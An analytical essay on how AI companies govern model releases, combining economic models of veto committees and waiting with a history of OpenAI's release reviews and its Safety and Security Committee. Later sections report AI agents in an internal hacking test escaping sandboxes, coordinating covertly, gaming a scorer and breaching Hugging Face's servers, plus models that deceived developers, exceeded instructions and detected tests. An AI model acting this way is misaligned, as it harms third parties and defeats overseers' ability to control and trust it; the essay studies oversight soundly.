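An uninformed committee may also refuse too much. In *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026) study a proposer who privately sees several workable options and submits one. The veto holder suspects that he has chosen the one that suits him best at her expense. In their main numerical example, he has eight options and she has a one-in-four chance of being able to evaluate the one he submits. His proposal benefits them both about 84 per cent of the time, but when she cannot evaluate it, she accepts it only about 17 per cent of the time. Overall, only 34 per cent of proposals pass. If she could never evaluate proposals, four options would be enough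 to make her refuse every time.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed principal approves the agent's proposal, while in Ali and colleagues' model, an uninformed veto holder mostly refuses. The results differ because a proposal can leave the veto holder worse off than doing nothing, whereas the agent's favourite project never does that to the principal. A committee that sees a delayed launch as the main danger will probably behave like the principal, and one that worries about catastrophe will behave more like the veto holder. Ali and colleagues also find that both sides can gain when the veto holder is more likely to be informed, because more good proposals then pass. Management may therefore have a commercial reason to pay for the committee's technical staff.

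### Waiting before an irreversible step

The third idea concerns timing. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, begin with a government that plans to dig a canal through Everglades National Park in Florida. Digging would permanently damage the ecology, but the government could postpone the canal and still build it next year. Going ahead now destroys the chance to act on better information, so the government should build now only if the benefits exceed the costs, including the loss of the park, by some margin.

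McDonald and Siegel calculated the margin for a project whose value changes randomly over time. If the value has no expected growth, its variance is 0.02 a year and the interest rate is 2 per cent, the investor should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. A project that would only break even today is worth 25 cents for every dollar of its cost if the investor is free to wait. More uncertainty raises both figures. In environmental economics, Arrow and Fisher had concluded in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that efficient policy will generally restrict an activity to some extent when its effects are uncertain and irreversible. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, applied similar reasoning to drug approval, modelling a regulator who learns over time and must decide when to stop.

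The same argument applies to a model launch. Suppose a model has a 75 per cent chance of being safe, in which case releasing it is worth 10, and a 25 per cent chance of being dangerous, in which case releasing it does harm of 20. Releasing it now is worth 2.5 on average, so an ordinary cost-benefit test favours the launch. But if another three months of testing would reveal whether the model is safe, the company could wait and release it only if it was. That is worth 7.5 on average, minus any loss from the delay, so waiting is better as long as that loss is less than 5.

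The result depends on the release being hard to undo. If the company could withdraw a dangerous model quickly and limit the loss to 2, releasing it now would be worth 7, and waiting would be better only if the loss from delay were less than 0.5. The result also depends on learning something during the delay. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on this benefit of waiting, states that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance. A committee that postpones a launch without ordering tests that could change its mind therefore incurs the loss from delay without any benefit.

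The argument for waiting is therefore strongest when a company plans to publish a model's weights. It is weaker when the model stays on the company's servers, although the company still can't take back a weapon recipe that a user has already copied. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model the more reversible case, in which a developer can first offer a system to a limited group of users, whose use may reveal its risks. The best policy in their model is to decide first whether to release the system at once or require a limited test, and then, after seeing the test results, whether to release it fully or withdraw it.

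A single decision at launch can't use information that only appears once people start using the model. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, examine this problem for company mergers, where the evidence arrives after the merger and undoing it is costly. The regulator may do best to keep the right to reconsider its approval, or in some circumstances to promise not to. An AI company faces the same choice when it decides whether its release committee can reopen an approval.

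Waiting also has downsides besides lost sales. The welfare model in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which covers open-weight releases, subtracts a yearly loss due to delay and, separately, the harm that builds up before release. If a committee delays a launch to customers while the company's own staff keep using the model, the delay does not reduce internal risks.

### The best case for deciding at release, and its price

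A review committee has the most evidence just before release. It can examine the finished model with the safeguards customers will get, whereas earlier in training it would see a version that might still change substantially. If the release is hard to reverse, this is also the last chance to act on the test results.

A release committee also has a definite question to answer, which is whether particular customers may use a particular model under particular conditions. It can write down its answer, and outsiders can later compare that answer with events. Questions during training are often much vaguer, such as whether an odd result justifies a pause. A definite question also makes responsibility clear. If the committee approves a launch after reading tests that showed a serious danger, the mistake is clearly the committee's. A body that has advised on dozens of training decisions may be judging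 its own earlier advice when it reviews the launch.

These are good reasons to have a review at release. But refusal is also most expensive then, even if everyone ignores sunk costs. Suppose a model will cost $100 million to build and bring in $120 million. Cancelling it before work begins gives up $20 million of profit, while cancelling it the day before launch gives up $120 million of revenue, because the company has already spent the $100 million. An expected harm worth $50 million would outweigh the loss from cancelling at the start, but not the loss from cancelling just before launch.

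Announced launch dates add pressure to approve. *Dynamic Stochastic Learning in Regulatory Optimization* (Carpenter and Grimmer, 2007) models a drug regulator that receives a bonus for approving a product by a deadline. The bonus lowers the standard of evidence the regulator applies before the deadline. Approvals become most likely just before the deadline and drop to almost nothing right after it, and the regulator makes more errors. A public launch date could affect a committee similarly if its members expect embarrassment or anger when the company misses it. However, management can choose a launch date that suits its own case, whereas the deadline in the model is imposed from outside.

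Competition also makes it harder to refuse a release. If a rival is about to offer an equally dangerous model, holding back prevents less harm and may send customers to a less careful company. Competition may also affect the information a reviewer gets. Guerreiro and colleagues describe a model by Callander and Li (2024) in which stronger competition makes it harder for regulators to get reliable information from better-informed firms.

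The SSC's members are not allowed to weigh shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety, so lost revenue alone should not sway them. Losing ground to a more reckless rival could still sway them, because it bears on OpenAI's mission.

The objection therefore applies most strongly to a bare veto. A committee that can require mitigations doesn't have to choose between a disruptive refusal and a weak proposal, provided it knows which safeguards to ask for and engineers can still add them. If the only adequate fix is to retrain the model, requiring that in August is nearly as disruptive as refusing, and the power to require mitigations loses much of its advantage over a veto.

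### Focus against breadth

A company could also let the same committee oversee training and internal use. The committee could then intervene while changes are still easy to make, but its members' attention would be spread over more decisions.

Let p be the share of a model's expected harm that arises before release, meaning that it has happened or become impossible to prevent by then. A flaw that enters during training but hurts only customers doesn't count towards p, since a reviewer at release could still catch it. A focused release review prevents a fraction a of the remaining harm, so it prevents a × (1 - p) of the total. A broad body prevents a smaller fraction, b, but of everything. Breadth is better when b is greater than a × (1 - p), which is the same as

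p > 1 - b/a

With illustrative values of a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. The broad body prevents 50 per cent of the total harm, however much of it arises before release. The focused review prevents 64 per cent if a fifth of the harm arises before release, but only 40 per cent if half does.

The comparison depends heavily on how much effectiveness a committee loses by widening its remit. If b is 0.7, the threshold falls to 0.125, and wider oversight does better even when nearly all the harm comes after release. If b is 0.2, perhaps because part-time directors cannot follow a training run or because engineers stop confiding in them, the threshold rises to 0.75.

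The formula slightly understates the value of a release review because it assumes that the review has no effect on earlier behaviour. If the prospect of a strict review prevents a fifth of the earlier harm, the threshold in the main example rises from 0.375 to 0.5. The formula also assumes that the broad body is equally effective at every stage, and it leaves out the value of good models that either body wrongly blocks.

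The trade-off comes from limited time and staff. If a company kept its specialised release review and paid other people to watch training and internal use, it would not have to give up *a* to gain breadth. Without that extra money, the choice depends on *p*, which differs between models. It is higher if the company uses a model internally for months before selling it, and it reaches 1 for a model the company never releases.

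## How reviews before release have worked in practice

OpenAI does not publish a list of the models its reviewers have examined. The public record consists mainly of disputes that leaked or reached a court and delays the company chose to announce. The known failures had four main causes: a partner company acted without approval, decision-makers received wrong information, testers had too little time, or the company decided that a change did not need the full procedure.

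### A partner's test in India

Sam Altman proposed a veto over releases before OpenAI was founded. In an October 2015 email that later became a trial exhibit, he suggested a safety board with himself and Elon Musk as its first members, and called it the "second key" for releasing anything.

The Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which reviewed OpenAI's models before the SSC existed, was a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. The two companies do not seem to have published its membership, so outsiders can't tell how many members worked for Microsoft or how senior they were.

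In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the DSB had reviewed it. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises a New Yorker investigation of the test, which drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to the investigation, OpenAI advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance.

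Microsoft changed its account of the test. When The New York Times asked about it in 2024, a spokesman said the test had not involved GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he confirmed that Bing had mixed in some results from an early version of GPT-4. He added that the DSB had not reviewed the tests beforehand but had approved them later.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, described the episode at the May 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She said that the model did not present a huge risk, but that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful" (TechCrunch, *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*). On cross-examination she agreed that, in her speculative opinion, OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company xAI. Her answer helps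 OpenAI's general reputation but is not evidence about whether Microsoft skipped the review.

The later approval supports Campbell's view that the danger was small, but the DSB gave its opinion too late to prevent the test. Even diligent, well-informed board members could have failed to stop it, because Microsoft had the model and was willing to use it without their consent. The SSC could face the same problem, since Microsoft is not one of the "controlled affiliates" it oversees. Whether the SSC could stop such a test today would depend on the contract between the two companies.

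### Wrong information about what reviewers had approved

OpenAI's directors learned about the Indian test from an employee, not from Altman. Keach Hagey, a biographer of Altman, reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that the employee mentioned it to one of the directors in a hallway after a long board meeting.

In late 2022, according to Hagey, Altman told the board that the DSB had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but when Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the documents, she found that it had approved only one. On a podcast in 2024, Toner said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Bret Taylor, who by then chaired the board, replied that an outside law firm's review had found that concerns about product safety were not the reason for Altman's brief removal in November 2023. Taylor's reply concerns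 the directors' motives and does not contradict Toner's account of the three enhancements.

A later dispute was about whether a model needed DSB review at all. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, testified about it in a video deposition shown to the jury. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had excused a new model from the review (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said "No." She had checked with Jason Kwon, formerly the company's general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's were "not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the DSB.

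Other accounts of the trial disagree about what happened next. Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released the model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review. Testimony by Murati, who sent the model for review, contradicts him. Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reports that Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified that the dispute came before a launch of GPT-4 Turbo in India. This account probably merges two events, because Microsoft's Indian test took place in 2022 and OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023.

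The evidence also comes from fewer independent witnesses than the coverage might suggest. McCauley was describing a conversation between two other people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote a long memo to the directors about Altman's honesty, but in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* he says that most of its screenshots came from Murati. Murati's evidence is the best available because it is firsthand and under oath. It is stronger evidence that Altman and Kwon gave different accounts than that Altman knew his own was wrong, since he could have misunderstood a lawyer.

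At the trial, Altman replied, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, which reports no specific answer from him about the DSB. Musk lost the case, but the verdict doesn't settle who was right about GPT-4 Turbo. Musk claimed that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, and the court could reject that claim without deciding what Altman had told Murati. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* argues that even the main question of the case remains unanswered.

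David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified as a paid expert on nonprofits for Musk's side. He said that if Molo's version were true, a board could not accept a chief executive who skipped a safety review and misled others about it, even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion depends on facts that Murati partly disputes, but he and Campbell make the same point about precedent. Even if a model turns out to be harmless, that is weak evidence that skipping its review was acceptable, because nobody could be sure it was harmless until someone had checked.

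In the GPT-4 Turbo case, the review happened because one executive doubted what she had heard and knew whom to ask. A part-time director would have been less likely to notice the problem. The SSC's chair now receives any safety information that goes to the for-profit company's directors, which would help if a false claim appeared in their papers but not if one executive made it to another in conversation.

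### Days instead of months

The first reports of shortened testing concerned GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. In July, the Sun Journal reported that, according to people familiar with the launch, OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week. Staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had not cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for its teams. A company representative who worked on the tests said they had been completed, but conceded that this was not the best way to do it.

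OpenAI gave a more favourable picture in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. More than 100 outside red teamers, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses, tested GPT-4o before launch. They spoke 45 languages between them and had access to versions of the model for several months.

Both accounts can be true, because the red teamers saw successive snapshots at different stages of training, while the hurried week was for formal tests of a version close to the one customers would get. Testing early snapshots can reveal many flaws, but the results are weak evidence about a model that has trained for another month. An OpenAI representative said managers had also agreed in April to launch an earlier, already tested version if the final tests found anything alarming. This was a sensible precaution, because reviewers could have rejected the new version without cancelling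 the launch.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers of OpenAI's o3 model had less than a week, whereas testers of GPT-4 had six months. One GPT-4 tester said that testers found some dangerous capabilities only two months into the work. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that it had tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote that it had examined o3 in a relatively short time and with simple tools.

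OpenAI's answer is partly convincing. Automated tests can run thousands of attempts overnight, so a week of testing in 2025 could cover more than a week in 2022. But automation speeds up only the tests that somebody has already thought of. A fixed set of tests is likely to miss the kind of capabilities that took two months to find, and a reviewer who reads only the results will not know that the tests missed them.

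Surveys of companies do not easily capture differences in how long testing lasted. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) asked developers whether outside organisations had tested a particular model for dangerous capabilities before its public release. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, said yes. That answer alone does not show whether the testing took three days or six months.

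### What counts as a release

Several models have reached the public without the safety report that usually accompanies a major launch. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, its usual document on safety tests. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, so it would not get one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. The company explained that the first version had been experimental. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card in August. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

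A missing report does not prove that nobody reviewed the model. Hendrycks's statement suggests that xAI did some testing, and OpenAI could have checked GPT-4.1 internally. Two of the companies' replies, though, rely on labels that the companies apply themselves, "not a frontier model" and "experimental". Both labels may be accurate, but millions of people can use an experimental model.

A less capable model can also create problems. After GPT-4.1 came out, the security company SplxAI tested it with safety instructions written for an earlier OpenAI model. According to CyberScoop, the researchers got better results after spending four to five hours writing new instructions from scratch. They thought less technical customers would probably reuse their old instructions and introduce new weaknesses as a result. These are ordinary product faults, not catastrophic ones, but customers could have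 learned about them from a report published at release.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and angry impulses. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI wrote afterwards that some expert testers had said before launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. It released the update anyway because automated tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like the new version, and it later called this the wrong decision.

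In this case, the reviewers noticed the problem in time, but under OpenAI's procedure an expert's unease about a model's personality was not a reason to stop a launch. OpenAI then changed the procedure so that behavioural faults, including deception and unreliability, could block a launch. The company could undo the damage quickly because the model ran on its own servers, which would have been impossible if it had published the weights.

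### The Safety and Security Committee's use of its powers

The board's power to stop a launch predates the SSC. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023) reported that OpenAI's safety plan let the board hold back a model even if management considered it safe. The plan also called for an internal advisory group to review safety reports and send them to the executives and the board, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023). This answered part of Toner's complaint, since the directors would no longer have to rely on Altman to tell them what reviewers had concluded.

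Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could, among other things, ask OpenAI to postpone a launch until it had put particular safeguards in place (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). He would not say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. He understood its remit to include theft of model weights, help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the effect of chatbots on users' mental health.

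Six months later, Kolter was more forthcoming under oath, testifying at the Musk trial that the committee had formally requested two delays. So the committee has used its power. Two is a small number compared with the well over a dozen models and major updates OpenAI released in the period, but it excludes informal requests and any launches that managers postponed because they expected the committee to object. "Request" is also milder than the wording of OpenAI's commitments to California, which let the committee "require" safeguards. A company would probably grant a request from a body that could insist, but Kolter's figure alone doesn't show that OpenAI did so both times.

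Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, told the Associated Press that he was cautiously optimistic about Kolter, particularly if the committee could hire staff. He thought the commitments could matter a great deal or could turn out to be "just the words on paper". Without details of what the committee asked for, the two requests are only modest evidence against the second possibility.

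GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, should have been an obvious case for the committee. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a pause about a month before the launch, after the model triggered OpenAI's safety protocols. In August, OpenAI announced tighter security for its research systems and more monitoring of its models' written reasoning. It classed Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, saying that with suitable tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the company told reporters on 1 September that Astra needed additional safety measures before launch. A phased rollout began two days later (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI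 begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*).

The release therefore changed in response to a safety assessment. It is not publicly known whether the SSC influenced this change. Management has to brief the committee on major releases, and Astra was plainly one, so the committee's members very probably saw the test results. They may have demanded the stronger safeguards, approved what management had already planned, or raised objections that management answered. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes outside evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research. The card covers Astra's internal deployment in less than a page.

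### Releases that safety concerns delayed or stopped

OpenAI's most expensive known refusal came later that month. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was much better at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. However, internal tests found that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions to finish a task.

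Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that the cancellation was announced a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and that some users said they would switch to Anthropic. He also points out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, which he gives as a reason to doubt that the cancellation was a publicity stunt. A company looking for good publicity could have found a less damaging way to get it. The case is good evidence that a company can cancel a release late, even when money and embarrassment are at stake.

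The cancelled launch is much weaker evidence about the SSC. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the test results, and Jackson's article treats the decision as the company's own without mentioning the committee. Management may have cancelled the launch before the committee had to consider it. The cancellation also applied only to the release. OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, and Jackson complains that outsiders have to trust the company to do so safely.

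On the day of the announcement, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, already on sale, had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. In these simulations, it invented identities to deceive developers and inserted malicious code into public software projects. Astra often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so it may behave better outside one. Still, OpenAI had approved Astra for release and stopped its successor within a month, and the public can't compare the standards it applied to each.

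Earlier delays were smaller. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019 because it worried about misuse. In June 2024 it postponed a new voice mode for ChatGPT by a month, partly to improve how the model detected and refused certain content. In July 2025 Altman delayed a model whose weights OpenAI intended to publish, saying the company needed more safety tests and could not take the weights back afterwards. Before release, OpenAI retrained the model for harmful tasks to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. The retrained model did not cross the company's High threshold, and OpenAI published the weights in August.

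The delay of the published-weight model is close to an ideal example of when waiting is justified, because publishing the weights was irreversible, the extra tests could have changed the decision, and the postponement lasted only weeks. Either of the last two delays might be among the two that Kolter counted, but OpenAI has not said that the committee was involved in them.

### What confidentiality hides

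Kolter had respectable reasons to stay silent in 2025, but his silence makes it impossible to judge the committee fairly. A committee that discusses how a model could help build a weapon should not publish its minutes, and engineers may speak more openly if their doubts will not appear in the press.

Suppose a safety review committee asks for a stronger filter and the company adds it before launch. Customers see a model with a good filter and never learn that an earlier plan left it out. The committee gets no credit, and critics who look for vetoes find none. Now suppose the committee receives misleading test results and approves a dangerous model that happens to cause no visible harm. Customers see an uneventful launch in that case too.

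The cases that become public are not a random sample. Failures at the DSB came out because a director asked for documents, former employees spoke to reporters and a rich litigant obtained sworn testimony. Successes have had no comparable route to the public, except when OpenAI saw some advantage in announcing a delay. A count of known failures and successes would therefore reflect who disclosed them more than how often review works.

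Staff are the most likely source of better information, and they take risks by providing it. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns outside their companies (Burga, 2024, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*). In October 2026, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives questioned OpenAI about safety researchers it had fired and asked Altman to protect whistleblowers, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

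Much of the information outsiders need would not help an attacker. After each launch, OpenAI could publish when the SSC received the test results, how long outside testers had to work, and whether the committee asked for changes. It could describe those changes a few months later, once the details were no longer sensitive.

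## Harm and decisions that come before any release

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The case resembles that of Larch, the invented model that got around a network restriction in March, when its release panel had nothing to review.

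### A test that reached another company's servers

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and use weaknesses in software. Many copies of the models worked as agents, each in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that should have kept it away from the internet and the other agents. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the test without some of the safeguards it uses in its products.

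The agents got around both restrictions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them improvised a message board, where they sent more than 70,000 messages and files and divided up the work of obtaining a passing score. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. METR concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the scoring program worked. They were trying to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the program did not perform.

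The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained limited internal data. They also used exposed credentials to get into accounts on four other services. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. The company calls the main model Internal Model 1 (IM1) and says it is similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part.

### The warnings before 19 July

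The first known warning came in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI has not said whom the team told.

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and saw that the agents were using a shared internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity crashed the service, and on 5 July responders discovered that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, closed the weaknesses they knew about and rebuilt it. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

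OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. But the on-call responders had seen it eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May.

The agents regained internet access on 8 July and compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. Another alert led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July, and on 20 July it linked the attack to its own models. It disclosed the link publicly on 21 July.

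The June advice is more defensible than it looks, because a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that resembles hacking, and stopping every suspicious run would stop many harmless ones. But the responders had also found agents communicating when they were meant to work alone, and that communication had nothing to do with the task. OpenAI later accepted that some of the early signals should have led to a faster response. The company had more than six weeks to act between the first sighting in May and the attack on Hugging Face.

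### Why a release review would not have seen the model

A release review starts when somebody proposes a release, and nobody proposed releasing IM1. The important decisions were whether to let a test continue in June and whether to restart it in July, and neither required a launch plan.

Even a review of the finished product might have missed the danger. OpenAI's customers use its models with standing instructions, filters that block dangerous requests and, in some products, a second model that checks risky actions, none of which were present in the test. OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with the software and instructions that surround ChatGPT, and found that these could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The company ran these experiments itself, after the event, but they suggest that reviewers who examined only the customer version would have seen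 far less of this behaviour than occurred in the laboratory.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, such as whether its monitors cover every use. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was working towards a role as an evaluator inside AI companies, but the timeline supports it.

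OpenAI later reviewed its training records and found that agents had increasingly probed the systems around them during a training run that contributed to IM1. Some of this behaviour had earned rewards, which made it more likely to recur. A reviewer with access to the records might have noticed the trend before anyone ran ExploitGym, although OpenAI already knew what to look for when it reviewed them.

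Release reviews still have some bearing on harm that occurs before release. OpenAI runs tests such as ExploitGym partly to decide which safeguards a product needs, so a release committee relies on the results and could ask how safely staff obtain them. The committee can also add to the danger by demanding good evidence, because the most informative tests of a model's hacking ability have few safeguards. A committee that requests such tests should find out who is monitoring them.

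OpenAI's rule requiring safeguards during development for models at the Critical threshold covered unreleased models, but it applied only once someone decided that a model had reached the threshold. On 7 August, more than three weeks after the intrusion at Hugging Face ended, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a different model that was not involved in the attack, might have reached it. The threshold gave staff no clear instructions for handling the warnings in May and June, because it was based on a model's capabilities and the warnings were about what agents were doing.

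### What the committee could have known and what it was told

The Safety and Security Committee had grounds to ask about IM1, because its remit covers both model development and deployment. OpenAI had promised the committee regular technical reports on current and future models, and the committee was also supposed to have regular contact with the safety and security teams. A member who heard about the June alert could have asked to see the logs and pressed for a halt.

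OpenAI's published accounts do not mention any briefing of the committee before 20 July. The committee may have received one, but probably nobody told it about the message board, since the leaders handling the July response did not know about the message board either. The chair's access to the for-profit company's board papers would not have helped if the information had stopped several levels below the directors. If the committee knew nothing, the most likely reason is that no rule required staff to tell it about a misbehaving research model, rather than that its members were careless.

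The committee's involvement after the discovery is documented, but only in outline. In its first announcement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was conducting its review "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". Staff were also regularly briefing the committee on the new restrictions on research systems and their effects. A week later, the company said it would go over the completed review with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group.

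The technical report of 26 August is less specific. OpenAI wrote that the investigation and repairs had gone through its "established safety governance processes" and described the general duties of the two bodies. It did state that the response teams reported regularly to executive leadership. The public therefore knows that the committee received briefings, but not whether it asked for changes, widened the inquiry or objected to any work restarting.

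### The limits of the outside investigation

OpenAI brought in two AI safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. METR gives the formal scope as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts its team read dated from 7 July or later.

Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They read or analysed about 1,300 transcripts, with much help from AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. METR stated that, apart from redactions it pointed out, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. It also admitted that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future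 had affected some judgement calls in drafting. To its credit, OpenAI extended the researchers' access twice when they found gaps in their data.

The result is strong independent evidence about what the models did during the attack, but not about how people responded. The remit excluded OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs, the earlier incidents in training and the later break-in to OpenAI's systems. METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's technical report, which it had not seen before publication. The account of what staff noticed in May, why they let the test continue in June and what leaders understood in July therefore comes from OpenAI itself. Anyone assessing the SSC would need independent evidence about those events.

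### Who stopped the training, and who may restart it

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had more evidence that its models behaved as intended. Smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI had already shut down IM1 on 25 July, stopping all training and use of the model.

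Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that the company had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring would add about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

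It is harder to establish who made these decisions. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained the pause to reporters, but the announcement does not mention any oversight body ordering or approving it.

| Decision | Who took it, according to OpenAI's published accounts | Stated part of the SSC |
|---|---|---|
| Let the test continue, 27 June | On-call staff advised that it need not stop | None |
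| Restart cybersecurity tests, 7 July | Not stated | None |
| Stop the test, 19–20 July | Incident responders | None |
| Restrict research systems, from 20 July | Not stated | Regular briefings |
| Stop all training and use of IM1, 25 July | Not stated | None |
| Pause reinforcement learning for two weeks | Not stated | None |
| Hold back the largest planned run | Not stated | None |

The present evidence is not enough to credit the SSC with the pause. Despite the blank in the last column, the committee might have insisted on the pause in private, and OpenAI might have had good reasons to present the decision as its own.

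The pause has several other possible explanations. Forlini noted that the Preparedness Framework committed OpenAI to pausing development if a model reached Critical. That probably explains part of the decision, but the dates don't fit perfectly. If the two-week pause was over by 18 August, it began no later than 4 August, three days before OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically, though it had made them more urgent.

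Pressure from staff and the public may have mattered too. After the attack, safety experts and AI company employees signed an open letter calling on developers to pace their progress. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry saw the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic as a direct result. Anthropic had paused some training after incidents involving its own agents, and it asked METR for an outside review.

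Anthropic then delayed a much larger piece of work, the training of its next model. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off the training by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Broad oversight is supposed to encourage decisions like this, made before anything has gone wrong. But the announcement does not show whether the directors or the Long-Term Benefit Trust asked for the delay, approved it or were only told about it, and Amodei could presumably have decided not to wait.

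OpenAI has also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who must approve its restart. Under the new monitoring system, a serious alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. This makes pausing the default, whereas on 27 June the test continued because nobody thought stopping it was necessary.

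OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be optimistic, because the company made its monitors better at recognising this type of behaviour while it was investigating the incident.

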